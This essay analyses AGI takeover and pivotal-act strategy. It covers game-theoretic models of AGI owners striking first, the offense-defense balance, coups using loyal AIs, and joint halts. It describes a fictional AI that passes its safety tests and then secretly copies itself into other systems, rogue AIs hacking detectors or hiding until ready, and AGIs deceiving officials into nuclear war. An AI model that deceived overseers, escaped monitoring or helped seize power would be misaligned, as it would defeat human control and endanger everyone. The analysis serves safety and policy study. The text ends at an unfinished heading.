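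In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic would thus use a lead to be more careful, whereas a developer planning a pivotal act would use it to stop everybody else. In a slow takeoff with several developers close together, the leader might rarely be far enough ahead to pause under such a policy. In a fast takeoff, it might have a large lead but only a few weeks to use it. The policy also doesn't settle what Anthropic would do if it expected a reckless rival to catch up during the pause.

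Eastern Eye reports that OpenAI has paused training on its most capable models until it is confident that it has better safeguards and alignment. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have also called for the industry to slow down. This suggests that company leaders are more willing to restrain their own systems than to attack anyone else's. But pausing is legal and reversible, so it is weak evidence of what they would do if they thought an attack was the only way to prevent extinction.

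### The danger of giving anyone this power

The controllers' reluctance may be good. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* lists several actors who might impose their values through an aligned AGI: the rulers of an authoritarian state, a company with badly designed rules, an ideologue, and a well-meaning person with blind spots. The result is good only if the creator is well-meaning and almost superhumanly skilled at respecting what everyone else wants. Herd worries that vicious people have been over-represented among leaders throughout history, and that control of an AGI would attract more of them.

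The post also describes a thought experiment in which you have an aligned AGI that will transform the world when you press a button. Before you press it, all eight billion people walk past you one at a time. Each hears what will happen, gets a gun, and may shoot you without punishment. The writer guesses that you would be dead before the hundredth person. The test is very demanding, since one determined objector can stop a change that everybody else wants. But even if only one person in a million objected that strongly, there would be 8,000 of them, and some might control armies.

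Stopping the rival projects might also force the developer to govern. A commenter on Critch's post asked what a team would do after melting the world's chips. The commenter argued that governments would treat the team as an enemy and rebuild their factories, so the team would need to defeat their armies and then either replace the governments or persuade them to cooperate. Someone suggested that an AGI could use propaganda instead, which might not anger governments. The commenter replied that controlling the world through propaganda is still ruling it.

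A small group may find it easier to seize power if AIs do the work that would otherwise require many people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that leaders have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to take part in a coup. AIs loyal to one leader would remove this check. The report also warns of AIs with secret loyalties and of a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful systems. If only a few people could command an intent-aligned AGI capable of a pivotal act, that would come close to the situation the report warns against.

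A developer can reduce this danger by training its AGI to refuse to help with a coup and by requiring several people to approve any major operation. Both precautions would also make a pivotal act less likely. If five people must all agree, and each independently has a 70% chance of agreeing, the chance of approval is about 17%. Even if they all agreed, the AGI might refuse the order, because an instruction to take control of the world's computers looks the same whether the people giving it want to save the world or rule it.

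## What happens if nobody acts and aligned AGIs spread

If the people in control never order a pivotal act, or their AGI refuses the order, other developers will build their own AGIs. Herd argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that the danger then is that some owner will order a takeover.

In Herd's scenario, the AGI builds factories that can copy themselves, underground or far from Earth if it has to, and uses them to become more intelligent. It then works on weapons until it finds one that will win with losses its owner accepts. It might attack the owners of rival AGIs with explosive drones, use fake messages to trick nuclear powers into firing at one another, or push asteroids off course. Herd doubts that better network security would prevent this, because the AGI could stay off the networks. The scenario depends on factories that run and reproduce without people, which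 nobody has built, and a hidden factory would still need materials and power.

The number of AGI owners could grow quickly, especially if somebody steals a model or releases one for anyone to download. A commenter on Herd's essay pointed out that people can currently turn an open model with good values into one that simply obeys, without making it much less capable. Herd expects that, if nothing stops the spread, self-improving AGI will eventually reach malcontents, including teenagers, who may strike first for no rational reason.

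### Whether the owners are in a prisoner's dilemma

Herd compares this situation to a prisoner's dilemma in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do. The game is played only once because a successful attack leaves nobody able to punish the attacker later.

But an owner is in a prisoner's dilemma only if he or she would rather conquer a peaceful rival than live alongside it. Suppose two owners can each wait or strike, and that both would prefer peace to victory, since a war would kill people and might go wrong. One owner's payoffs might be:

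| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Owner waits | 4 | 0 |
| Owner strikes | 3 | 1 |

If the rival waits with probability p, the two choices are worth, on average:

waiting = 4p

striking = 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p

Waiting is better if p is above 0.5. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each player will hold back if sure enough that the other will too.

Changing the 3 to a 5 turns the game into a true prisoner's dilemma. Striking is then worth one point more than waiting, whatever the rival does, so an owner would strike even if they were certain of the rival's good intentions.

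Even the assurance game gets much harder with more owners. Suppose there are ten. An owner who waits gets 4 if all nine rivals also wait, but 0 if any of them strikes. Waiting is best only if the chance that all nine will wait is above 50%. If the rivals decide independently, the owner must be about 93% confident that each one will wait, because 0.93⁹ is about 0.52.

Real owners would probably differ in how much they wanted to win. Suppose each of the nine rivals has a 10% chance of being someone who will attack whatever happens. The chance that none of them is such a person is only about 39%, so an owner who prefers peace should strike too. A few ambitious people could start a war among owners who mostly wanted to avoid one. Similar reasoning is behind Herd's later view that somebody will probably attempt a pivotal act.

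Making peace more valuable would reduce the urge to strike first, which is why Herd welcomed the idea of sharing the wealth from AGI fairly. If peace is worth 10 instead of 4, an owner with one rival needs only 12.5% trust in that rival instead of 50%. With nine rivals, the trust needed in each falls from 93% to about 79%. But wealth wouldn't deter someone who wants power for its own sake or wants to destroy everything.

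*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes a similar argument about states deciding whether to build superintelligence. It describes their choice as a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. In its example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice if the chance that the rival also holds back is above one in nine. States need less trust to avoid a race when the race is more dangerous.

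This is less reassuring about AGI owners than about states that have not yet built anything. A state can watch for new data centres, which take a long time to build, but it may be unable to notice that a rival has told an existing AGI to prepare an attack in secret.

An owner might also strike even knowing the attack could end in disaster. In another example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States believes building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. If the United States doesn't build it, there is a 20% chance China will, which the United States considers equally bad. A government that cares most about its own survival therefore builds it, even though doing so puts all of humanity at risk. An AGI owner could reason the same way if they thought attacking had a 10% chance of ending in ruin and waiting had a 20% chance.

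The kind of game the players are in may depend on how close together they are. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. In this model, races are most likely when the states are almost level and fear each other's victory more than losing control of the AI. If both consider loss of control bad enough, they prefer a joint pause, but each still worries that the other will take advantage of it. A smaller prize for the winner makes a pause easier to sustain. The preprint assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and doesn't model attacks.

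A slow takeoff would probably keep several AGI owners almost level, and Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to race is strongest in that situation. But if a slight lead is worth little, there is also little to gain from winning. They also describe a case in which the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe while a weaker, less fearful rival keeps racing. This resembles Herd's worry that decent owners will wait while somebody worse attacks.

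### How the danger grows with the number of owners

Even if every owner is very unlikely to attack, the risk adds up over many owners and many years. The table below gives the trust required in each rival in the assurance game above, and the chance of at least one attack in 20 years if each owner has a 0.1% chance of attacking each year. The 0.1% figure is invented, and the calculation treats every owner and every year as independent.

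| Owners | Trust needed in each rival | Chance of an attack within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | About 4% |
| 5 | 84% | About 10% |
| 10 | 93% | About 18% |
| 100 | 99.3% | About 86% |
| 500 | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |

Waiting could be the right choice for every owner in any particular year, and an attack could still happen eventually. With 500 owners, there is about a 61% chance that an owner's 499 rivals will all wait for the next year, which is enough to make waiting the better choice in the assurance game. Yet at the same yearly odds, somebody will almost certainly attack within 20 years. Owners who look further ahead may therefore feel more pressure to strike early than those who think only about next year.

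The assumption of independence probably exaggerates the total. One crisis might push several owners to attack at once, and copies of the same model might share a fault. If attacks cluster in this way, the same average risk per owner produces fewer separate occasions when attacks start, so the chance of no attack is higher. But the 500th owner may well be more reckless than the fifth, because the first owners will be governments and large companies. The table also counts attempts, many of which might fail.

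Herd found it reassuring that the world has survived with nuclear weapons so far, but noted that only nine countries have them. A commenter on Herd's essay objected that more participants would strengthen deterrence, because everyone else has a reason to unite against an aggressor.

Deterrence can turn the prisoner's dilemma above into an assurance game. In that dilemma, attacking a waiting rival is worth 5 and peace is worth 4. If punishment by other owners would leave the attacker with 0, a chance of punishment above 20% makes attacking worth less than peace on average. With more owners, somebody is more likely to be able and willing to punish an attacker. But for 500 owners to be as safe as five, each would have to be a hundred times less likely to attack, with about one chance in 100,000 a year.

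Punishment also requires the others to notice the attack, identify the attacker and still be able to respond. Nuclear powers can usually rely on this because a missile launch is visible and submarines can survive a strike. The attacker Herd describes hides until it is ready, then tries to win before anyone can respond. Deterrence also has no effect on someone who doesn't mind dying.

The early nuclear age is still the best precedent for a world in which the first developer does not act. Another commenter noted that the United States didn't stop the Soviet Union from building an atomic bomb, although doing so might have preserved its monopoly. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But unlike AGIs, bombs can't design better versions of themselves, so the balance between nuclear powers changes slowly enough for governments to adjust. Herd thinks the world could survive for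 a while with a handful of superintelligences controlled by a few governments, but not indefinitely unless the AIs found ways to cooperate that nobody has yet thought of.

### Whether Herd contradicts himself

The commenter who thought that a winning first attack would itself be a pivotal act also argued that if a pivotal act is too hard, attacking first doesn't win, because the attacker can't prevent others from building new AIs that replace its own. Either way, one of Herd's two claims about slow takeoff seems to be false.

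Herd answered that a pivotal act can be possible but bloody. Decent people may put it off until the only thing that would still work is even worse, such as a nuclear war, and a more selfish AGI owner may act first.

His answer is incomplete but sound, because a ruthless attacker has an easier task than a well-meaning developer. In the earlier example, a pivotal act in a slow takeoff with unprepared rivals had about a 24% chance of success. That figure includes a 0.8 chance of avoiding retaliation, which doesn't apply to an attacker who accepts retaliation. If this attacker is also willing to kill anyone who might rebuild, the chance of preventing rebuilding might rise from 0.6 to 0.95. With the same AI, the overall chance then doubles to about 48%.

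Herd's claims that a pivotal act is difficult and that the first attacker wins can also both be true if the first describes the first AGI and the second describes a later one. The first AGI may be too weak to stop its rivals, while a system built two years later may be strong enough. By then, several owners may have similar systems, leaving the original developer with no special advantage.

A decent owner could use the later system for a pivotal act, but might not act first. Suppose nine cautious owners each have a 1% chance of acting in a given year, while one reckless owner has a 20% chance. The reckless owner is then more than twice as likely to act first as the nine cautious owners combined.

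The objection still has force if defence stays strong. An owner who can't keep rivals down gains nothing lasting by attacking, and a competent AGI would presumably point this out. Herd's argument therefore works only if AGI spreads and some later system makes a surprise attack decisive, or at least makes an owner believe that it would be. A mistaken belief would be enough to start a war that killed a large part of humanity, even if nobody won.

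### When defenders can't afford to wait

Tyre's case for a pivotal act, in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, applies even if the best system is never far ahead of the next best. It requires only that someone can cheaply or quietly develop a weapon that favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side.

To explain how intelligence can outweigh resources, Tyre imagines two AIs fighting with fleets of drones, one scoring 100 on some scale of intelligence and the other 150. He asks how many extra drones the less intelligent AI needs to make the fight even. If it needs only a few, people can protect themselves by keeping control of most of the world's factories and weapons. If it needs a hundred times as many, even a small lead in intelligence is extremely dangerous.

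Weapons are easier to ban if they are expensive to make. There is little direct defence against nuclear weapons, but they need scarce uranium and a long, conspicuous development programme, so the world has been able to limit how many states have them. If anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass, a ban would be hopeless. Governments might be able to ban an expensive AI-designed weapon, but they would have to identify it before an AI invented it.

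Tyre thinks such a weapon probably exists, because the attacker chooses how to fight. For example, if there are 20 ways to attack and each independently has a 5% chance of being impossible to defend against, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them is. The attacker also has to discover which one, but a superintelligence would be expected to excel at that kind of problem.

A reader of Tyre's argument objected that by this logic Russia should have defeated Ukraine easily, since it could choose among many ways to attack, but it didn't. A weapon that gives attackers an advantage in one part of a war also may not win the whole war. Germany lost the First World War even though its submarines severely disrupted Allied shipping in the Atlantic.

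Tyre replied that Russia has nuclear weapons that could annihilate Ukraine, but it wanted to conquer the country instead. He also suspected that history is misleading, because wars last long enough to be memorable only when neither side can win quickly. He remained unsure. His first reply is persuasive for an attacker content to rule a ruined planet, but most owners would want to keep the cities and the people, which rules out many of the most effective weapons. The selection argument is therefore stronger for destruction than for conquest.

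Tyre thinks that even if defence has the advantage when the first AGIs arrive, it may not keep it. Armoured knights, for example, dominated warfare until longbows and firearms made them vulnerable. He expects each new generation of AI scientists, perhaps only months after the last, to invent weapons that could shift the balance again. A single shift towards offence might be enough for disaster. Each generation can also invent new defences, but a defence that arrives a month after the decisive weapon may be useless.

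Superintelligences might fight differently from humans. Human armies build a weapon, discover the countermeasure, and look for a way around it. Tyre suggests that superintelligences could work out this sequence in advance and build only the weapons and defences that matter at the end of it. He doesn't claim to know who would benefit from this.

If the conditions don't hold, many AIs of similar strength could punish any one of them that attacked, and each would have a reason to join in because it couldn't defeat all the others. A hostile AI would have to get rich first, perhaps by trading shares or selling better products, and attack only when it had an advantage in resources as well as intelligence. This might take months or years, giving people a chance to notice. One of Tyre's readers suggested that a friendly AGI might therefore be able to wait until a new AGI proved hostile, as long as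 it intervened before that AGI had the resources to do much harm.

### Whether good AGIs could defend against bad ones

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), the AI researcher Steve Byrnes doubts that good AGIs would be enough to defend against out-of-control ones. He thinks attackers would often have the advantage, people wouldn't trust the good AGIs with the power they needed, and the good AGIs might lack resources. He also thinks better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society are unlikely to solve these problems. The remaining options are extreme, such as preventing anyone from building an AGI or relying on friendly AGIs that people can't correct, and he considers them unlikely to happen.

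Byrnes mainly worries about an AGI that escapes human control and wants to kill everyone, possibly by starting a nuclear war. Herd finds this less likely because he expects AGIs to follow instructions and their first owners to avoid apocalyptic attacks. They disagree about who would attack, but both think ordinary defences would probably fail. An owner willing to give the order could use an AGI to cause the same catastrophe.

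*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a forum post from 2025, compares attack and defence in several kinds of conflict. Its assessments are guesses, as the post acknowledges, but they help to locate the danger:

| Kind of conflict | Present balance | What could strengthen defence |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Strongly favours attack | Faster detection and vaccines |
| Cyber | Moderately favours attack | Automatic repairs and mathematically verified code |
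| Propaganda on a large scale | Unclear, perhaps favours attack | AI that checks claims and detects manipulation |
| Physical attack | Depends on the situation | Better surveillance and hardened infrastructure |
| Competition for economic resources | Uncertain | Well-behaved AIs that leave few openings for hostile ones |

The post warns against averaging the rows, because strong defences elsewhere don't help if an attacker can win one kind of conflict and that victory is enough to take over the world. This is Tyre's selection argument with the useful addition that the victory must be sufficient for takeover. Winning a propaganda campaign in one country, for example, doesn't defeat the rest of the world.

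Biology looks like the weakest point. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, on an "asymmetry between attack and defense in biology", though he allows that future technology might shift the balance towards defence. One of Herd's critics agreed that biotechnology favours attackers but doubted that enough other fields do for the first attacker to win in general. A plague is a much better tool for an owner who wants to kill people than for one who wants to rule, who would need to have protected a large group of supporters.

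Cyber conflict is harder to judge. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists nine arguments from the literature that it favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. AI may affect cyber conflict early and strongly because the field is already digital, so developers can quickly apply what AI learns and feed the results back into its training. The same techniques often help both sides. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that a system that recognises patterns can detect an intrusion or help an intruder avoid detection. Which side gains depends on who uses the system, for what purpose and under what rules.

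Legal limits give attackers an advantage. The owners of a defensive AGI are legally responsible for what it does, so it can't break into someone else's computers merely because it suspects a plot. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* notes that if the owner of a dangerous AGI wants it to take over, others may have no right to stop it until it breaks the law. An attacker who ignores the law can steal computing power and money from the start. Governments could give defensive AGIs wider powers, but doing so would bring some of the dangers of a pivotal act.

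The post also describes a fictional case in which defence works. An AI called LogiCore-7 passes its safety tests, then secretly copies itself into other companies' systems. Security software detects unusual traffic, a separate monitoring system detects that the AI is using too much computing power, and people disconnect it in time. Several imperfect defences can work together even if each might fail alone. If an attacker has a 30% chance of getting past each of three independent defences, it has less than a 3% chance of getting past all three. But LogiCore-7 operates inside networks that people monitor, and they would see far less of what an AGI did in a hidden factory.

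An attacker may not need a new weapon. In a comment on *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Herd named nuclear weapons as the biggest risk, because humanity already has them aimed at itself. An AGI that could deceive a few officials during a crisis might cause more destruction than one that spent years inventing a new weapon. This threat is unusually easy to reduce in advance, by giving officials more time to decide and more reliable ways to check a warning.

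### Whether many AGIs are safer than one

The spread of AGIs could also make people safer, because having only one AGI is dangerous too. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare the two cases in a thought experiment where each new AGI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If one AGI defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it is friendly. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be friendly, and people can ally with them as small countries ally with larger ones. The philosophers tentatively conclude that many AGIs would be safer, unless the AGIs fight long wars in which humans become civilian casualties.

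Whether many AGIs are safer than one depends on how many friendly AGIs it takes to protect humanity. If each of 100 independent AGIs has a 10% chance of being friendly, there is about a 98% chance that at least five are friendly, but only about a 0.2% chance that at least 20 are. Many AGIs are therefore much safer than a single AGI with the same 10% chance if five friendly ones are enough, but less safe if it takes 20.

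Which of these cases applies depends largely on the balance between attack and defence. If each of ten AGIs has a 10% chance of being friendly, the chance that at least one is friendly is about 65%. The same is true of hostility if each has a 10% chance of being hostile. Having more AGIs therefore helps if one friendly AGI can protect everyone, but hurts if one hostile AGI can kill everyone. In Herd's scenario all the AGIs obey their owners, so the outcome depends on how many owners are decent.

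Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also examine whether the first AGI would let others survive. In their basic model, it attacks as soon as it can, and the second prepares a defence as soon as it can. The lag is how long after the first AGI's takeoff the second one's begins. If both takeoffs last equally long, only one AGI survives when

attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes ten. If the second AGI is four months behind, its defence is ready about 130 days after the first AGI can start preparing an attack, which is about 100 days too late. If it is 12 days behind, its defence is ready on day 22 and both survive. These are the two lags from the earlier example of a tenfold speed-up, so how many AGIs survive could depend on whether the follower's research speeds up at the same time as the leader's.

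The length of takeoff cancels out of the formula because it delays both AGIs equally. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that it has no direct effect on whether one AGI or several survive. A slow takeoff may still affect the outcome indirectly by shortening the lag or giving the second AGI's makers time to prepare a defence.

In the model, the first AGI acts on its own, but the controllers of an obedient AGI might hesitate, which would add to the attack time. With a lag of four months, a delay of more than 100 days would give the second AGI time to defend itself. Hesitation could therefore lead to a world of many AGIs even if the first one had a large enough lead to prevent it.

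A world with many aligned AGIs would have some advantages. If one AGI is going to control everything, its makers must get its values right the first time. With many AGIs, people can learn from the mistakes in early systems and correct them in later ones, which is how they have made most technologies safer. A few badly behaved AGIs might not be fatal if the others could contain them, just as a well-run society survives some crime. Developers would also have less reason to neglect safety, because being a few months behind in the race would matter less.

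An AGI with a slight lead might still grow faster than the others and gradually take over without a sudden attack. The others could combine against it, as players of strategy games do when one empire becomes too large. They would need to recognise the threat in time and trust one another enough to cooperate. They would also fail if the leader grew so fast that it became stronger than all of them combined before they reached an agreement.

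Many AGIs could be bad for people even without a war. AIs that devote all their resources to growth may outcompete those that spend some on human welfare, and even AIs that start with good values may drift away from them. Security makes the choice between one AGI and many harder, because defences that stop a hostile AGI from taking over also stop a friendly one from shutting down a dangerous project. Better protection of rival laboratories therefore makes a world of many AGIs, and these risks, more likely.

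A commenter on Herd's essay thought that in a very slow takeoff people would probably lose control peacefully. They would hand over more and more decisions to AIs as the AIs became better at making them, until most of the important players were AIs. Herd agreed that this was plausible, but thought people could retire on the proceeds of the AGI-run economy if they stayed in charge of it, even if only nominally. Otherwise they would either die out or survive as a small group that the AGIs kept for historical interest.

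## Stopping dangerous AGI by joint action instead of one act

If nobody acts to stop dangerous AGI, AGI owners may end up fighting one another. A developer that acts alone gains power over everyone else. Critch's pivotal process is meant to avoid both outcomes by having many states and companies share the work.

### Critch's AI immune system

Critch's example in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* is an "AI immune system". In this example, the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and machines around the world can emit non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI.

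If one institution imposed this system on the world, that would be a pivotal act. In a pivotal process, several states and companies would each provide a part. Some would design and build the emitters, and others would install them on their own territory. The companies that run the internet's software, cables and satellites would presumably secure that infrastructure.

Critch thinks joint action is safer because it happens piece by piece. If the first emitters were faulty, for example, other countries could wait for better ones. He also thinks it is easier, because no developer alarms the others by preparing to change the world alone, and none has to hire people willing to attack other companies. Such people would make their own chief executive nervous, since one might steal a copy of the AGI and use it against the company.

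Critch doesn't predict that this would work. States and companies would have to solve many coordination problems, and he leaves open whether the immune system would be enough to make humanity safe.

### How much monitoring and force a joint scheme needs

Yudkowsky found Critch's example too vague to judge. He asked whether "way more secure" meant that superhuman AGIs had rewritten the world's software so nobody could break into it. He imagined a global dictatorship that ran the emitters and monitored every computer, with AI drones to kill political leaders who objected. Somebody would have to control the drones, and nobody could be sure those people would stay friendly.

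Other readers raised practical problems. One suspected that a non-nuclear pulse emitter would in practice be a missile with a special warhead, so a false alarm would mean a missile launch. If the suspected AI seemed to be in China or Russia, firing an American missile at it might start a war. If the system watched a billion computers and wrongly identified one in a million of them each year, it would attack 1,000 computers a year by mistake. If ten computers really were running rogue AIs, false alarms would outnumber real ones by a hundred to one.

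A rogue AI might also hack the detector. The same reader argued that engineers can already build machines that are practically impossible to hack, with fixed code, very limited connections and several computers that check one another. But another reader pointed out that the detector couldn't be so simple. It would have to analyse large amounts of data from unsafe systems, and its operators would have to keep updating it. A clever AI could use either the data or the updates to hack it. An AI could also behave like an ordinary project until it had moved to hardware that the pulses couldn't damage.

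Anyone who wants to stop every dangerous project, whether one company or a hundred governments, has to find them all and do something about those who refuse to stop. How much monitoring this takes depends on how much equipment a dangerous project needs. As long as it needs an enormous data centre, inspectors can concentrate on the largest sites and the few factories that make the best chips, and governments can refuse to sell chips to a country that won't admit inspectors.

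Better algorithms would gradually make this impossible. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold or tenfold a year. If a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today, in five years it would need about 190 at the lower rate and one at the higher rate. A scheme that limited data centres but let this research continue would therefore have to move towards monitoring every computer, as Yudkowsky described. Stopping the research as well would delay this, but governments would then have to police what scientists study.

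Yudkowsky now supports a worldwide halt, so his reply is best read as a demand for detail rather than an argument against joint action. Joint control does change who holds the power. If several governments must agree before anyone fires an emitter, none can easily use the system to conquer the others. But one of those governments could also block the system's use against its own suspect project.

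### Acting together once a few AGIs exist

Critch's process can begin before anyone has an AGI. Herd hopes that the first people to talk to a superhuman AGI will think about world politics and see how dangerous it would be to let such systems spread. He describes several things they might then do together.

If only a few people or governments hold AGIs, and their values are similar, they could perform a collective pivotal act. Herd thinks this is more likely if political pressure has prepared them for it, or if their AGIs invent better ways to cooperate. The holders would need to trust one another not to turn the operation against a partner, and everyone outside the group would still see it as an attack.

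They could instead declare a worldwide moratorium on developing and spreading AGI, and enforce it with their own AGIs, using as little force as possible. They would promise to share the benefits widely, in the hope that other governments would join, at least on paper. Those governments would have reason to doubt the promise, because they would have little power to enforce it after giving up their own projects. Letting them host some of the AGIs' hardware would give them a guarantee, but it would also spread the technology the moratorium is supposed to contain.

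A coalition of loosely cooperating AGIs could watch the whole world for violations, though its members would also have to watch one another. Herd mentions an idea from the researcher Steve Omohundro for using encryption to do this without exposing everyone's private life. Herd doesn't know whether this is possible, and says the outcome would not be nice without privacy.

All of this gets harder as the number of holders grows. The table uses invented probabilities, assuming that each holder independently has a 90% chance of joining a collective act and a 2% chance each year of having its model stolen. It also gives the number of pairs of holders who would have to check each other.

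| Holders | Chance that all join | Pairs to check | Chance of a theft within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 3 | 6% |
| 5 | 59% | 10 | 10% |
| 10 | 35% | 45 | 18% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 1,225 | 64% |

The group might not need every holder to join if its members could contain those who stayed out. But each holdout would already have an AGI, so it would be much harder to stop than a laboratory still trying to build one. An international inspectorate would replace most of the separate checks between pairs of holders if all the holders trusted it.

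One commenter proposed an alliance whose founders would tell an obedient AGI to align itself with the combined goals of all humanity, then invite others to join. Each new member would add chips and money, making it harder for outsiders to keep up. The alliance would work only if most AGI holders preferred joining to acting alone, and if those who acted alone fell behind.

Herd doesn't expect a moratorium to last forever. He hopes the holders would use the time, and their obedient AGIs, to work out how to build a superintelligence with good values, then release it to act on its own before a sociopath gained control. The countries that had accepted the moratorium would have to agree on those values, and could face the same hurried choice as the electorate in the story of Dave's AI. Herd concluded that none of the suggestions he had received looked workable, and was left hoping the danger would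 be so obvious that people wouldn't allow it.

### Using early AI systems to prepare

A joint halt would be easier if people had better ways to detect violations and keep promises before the first AGI arrived. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people should prepare by using as much AI labour as they can to get better at making each new level of AI safe, judging how dangerous the next level would be, and holding back when necessary.

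AI systems could help with the first by doing alignment research, repairing insecure software and speeding up vaccine development. They could help with the second by forecasting and designing tests. Their help with the third matters most for joint action. They might find deals that benefit every side, design ways for states to prove they are keeping their promises, and develop chips that report how their owners use them. They might also enable inspections that would reveal a violation without revealing other secrets. Carlsmith's list includes cyberattacks that shut down dangerous projects, so his approach doesn't rule out force.

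Carlsmith thinks looking for a single pivotal act is misleading. A huge number of modest improvements by different people and systems could have the same effect, and he calls this a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". It resembles Critch's process, except that AI does much of the work.

A pause would achieve more during what Carlsmith calls a "sweet spot" than before it. In this period, AI systems are capable enough to radically improve safety but can't yet take over the world, given people's precautions. A one-year pause gives researchers 1.2 years' worth of work if AI makes safety research 20% faster, but five years' worth if AI makes it five times as fast.

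Carlsmith admits that this stage may never come, or may not last long. Waiting at that stage would also be more dangerous, because the systems would be closer to being able to overpower people and could drive rapid progress if anyone used them for capabilities research. He adds that people have good reason to doubt a developer who promises to race ahead until the danger is close and then hold back. Earlier restraint could make later restraint easier, because governments would have practised cooperating and would already have some of the inspectors and equipment they needed.

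His plan depends on a race between two feedback loops. In one, better AI helps build still more capable AI. In the other, better AI improves safety, which lets people use more capable AI without losing control. A critic doubts that the second loop exists in the way the first obviously does. He sees no reason to expect AI to help safety research as much as capabilities research, and he sees strong incentives to use it for capabilities. If a company devotes 5% of its AI labour to safety, making that labour ten times as productive still leaves the other 95% working on something else.

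Outsiders can't easily check how AI companies balance capabilities and safety. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic didn't let it compare the computing power used for each, according to *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026).

### Proposals for an international halt

MIRI researchers have drafted an international agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it can be done safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and check how their owners use them. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. The draft provides much of the detail that Yudkowsky asked Critch for.

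The drafters list several drawbacks of the agreement. Everyone would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, and inspections might leak secrets. Industry and financial markets would lose money. The agreement could also help somebody establish an authoritarian regime, though the drafters think the present course is more likely to do so. They accept these drawbacks because they consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous.

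Such a halt might have to last a long time. As Carlsmith understands them, MIRI's leaders don't think AI or ordinary human researchers can make enough progress on alignment, so they want to wait for researchers whose intelligence has been greatly enhanced. A moratorium that had to last for decades while algorithms improved would need much stronger enforcement than one meant to last two years.

Another proposal is for states to build advanced AI together instead of halting development. The argument is that governments will recognise a decisive capability only after somebody has it, so they will be tempted to attack a leading rival early. A shared programme with multilateral inspections would leave no rival to attack. States would begin with modest cooperation and tighten the rules as they gained confidence. This would still concentrate enormous power in one project, and its members would have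 to stop any one state from taking it over.

A slowdown by American AI companies might also slow China, although opponents often say that China would continue and take the lead. Chinese laboratories train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American companies have already tested, and obtain secrets through spies or gossip. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American developers closely. If American companies waited six months longer to release each model, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, so the gap might not shrink much.

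Limiting American companies' chips would reduce the lead more, but perhaps less than one might expect. Suppose better chips and algorithms together multiply a company's effective computing power tenfold each year. Halving its chips would then set it back by log 2 / log 10, or about 0.3 years (three and a half months). That is a large part of a six-month lead, but some of the lead would remain even if Chinese companies continued at full speed. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States does not necessarily need an agreement with China to regulate its own developers. This applies only to a slowdown. If American developers stopped completely, China would eventually overtake them, so a worldwide halt needs China's consent.

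### Whether a slow takeoff would wake people up

The critic who expected other AGIs to follow soon after the first also had a larger objection, that Herd assumed society would hardly react to the arrival of AGI. That would be almost impossible in a slow takeoff, because years before the most advanced systems became superintelligent, people would see AI do research better than graduate students, put huge numbers of people out of work and fill the internet with propaganda. Most people decide which dangers to take seriously by what those around them think, so a few years of visible change would shift public opinion and, with it, what a government could do.

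Herd replied that his argument depended on people making bad decisions, "which people do constantly", not on anybody sleepwalking. A government might understand the danger perfectly and still build an AGI because it feared that others would. Herd also asked how a world with many AGIs would be safe even if everybody was paying attention, which the critic had not explained.

A third participant thought people would find it very hard to accept being a bit worse off now to prevent a possible catastrophe later, and said they had ignored many such warnings without suffering the catastrophe. Herd answered that people had prevented some catastrophes by listening to the warnings. He added that only one or a few well-informed actors needed to heed the warning and prevent AGI from spreading. If he is right, the critic's awakening matters mainly for its effect on the few people who control the first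 AGIs.

A gradual takeoff could make people less worried about AI. One essay on slow takeoff points out that each year in which AI becomes more capable without causing a disaster makes the warnings sound more alarmist. People have given up dangerous technologies mostly when the harm was already visible or when they had little to lose. Governments restricted the pesticide DDT when it was nearly wiping out several bird species, and airships were already losing to aeroplanes before the Hindenburg disaster. Scientists did investigate whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but the first test gave them a clear point by which to decide. In a slow takeoff, each new system differs only a little from the last, so no release stands out as the one to stop.

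The essay's most encouraging precedent is the Asilomar Conference, after which biologists voluntarily limited some experiments with recombinant DNA until they knew more about the risks. But their field was small and involved far less money and rivalry between states than AI does now.

### What AI companies did in 2026

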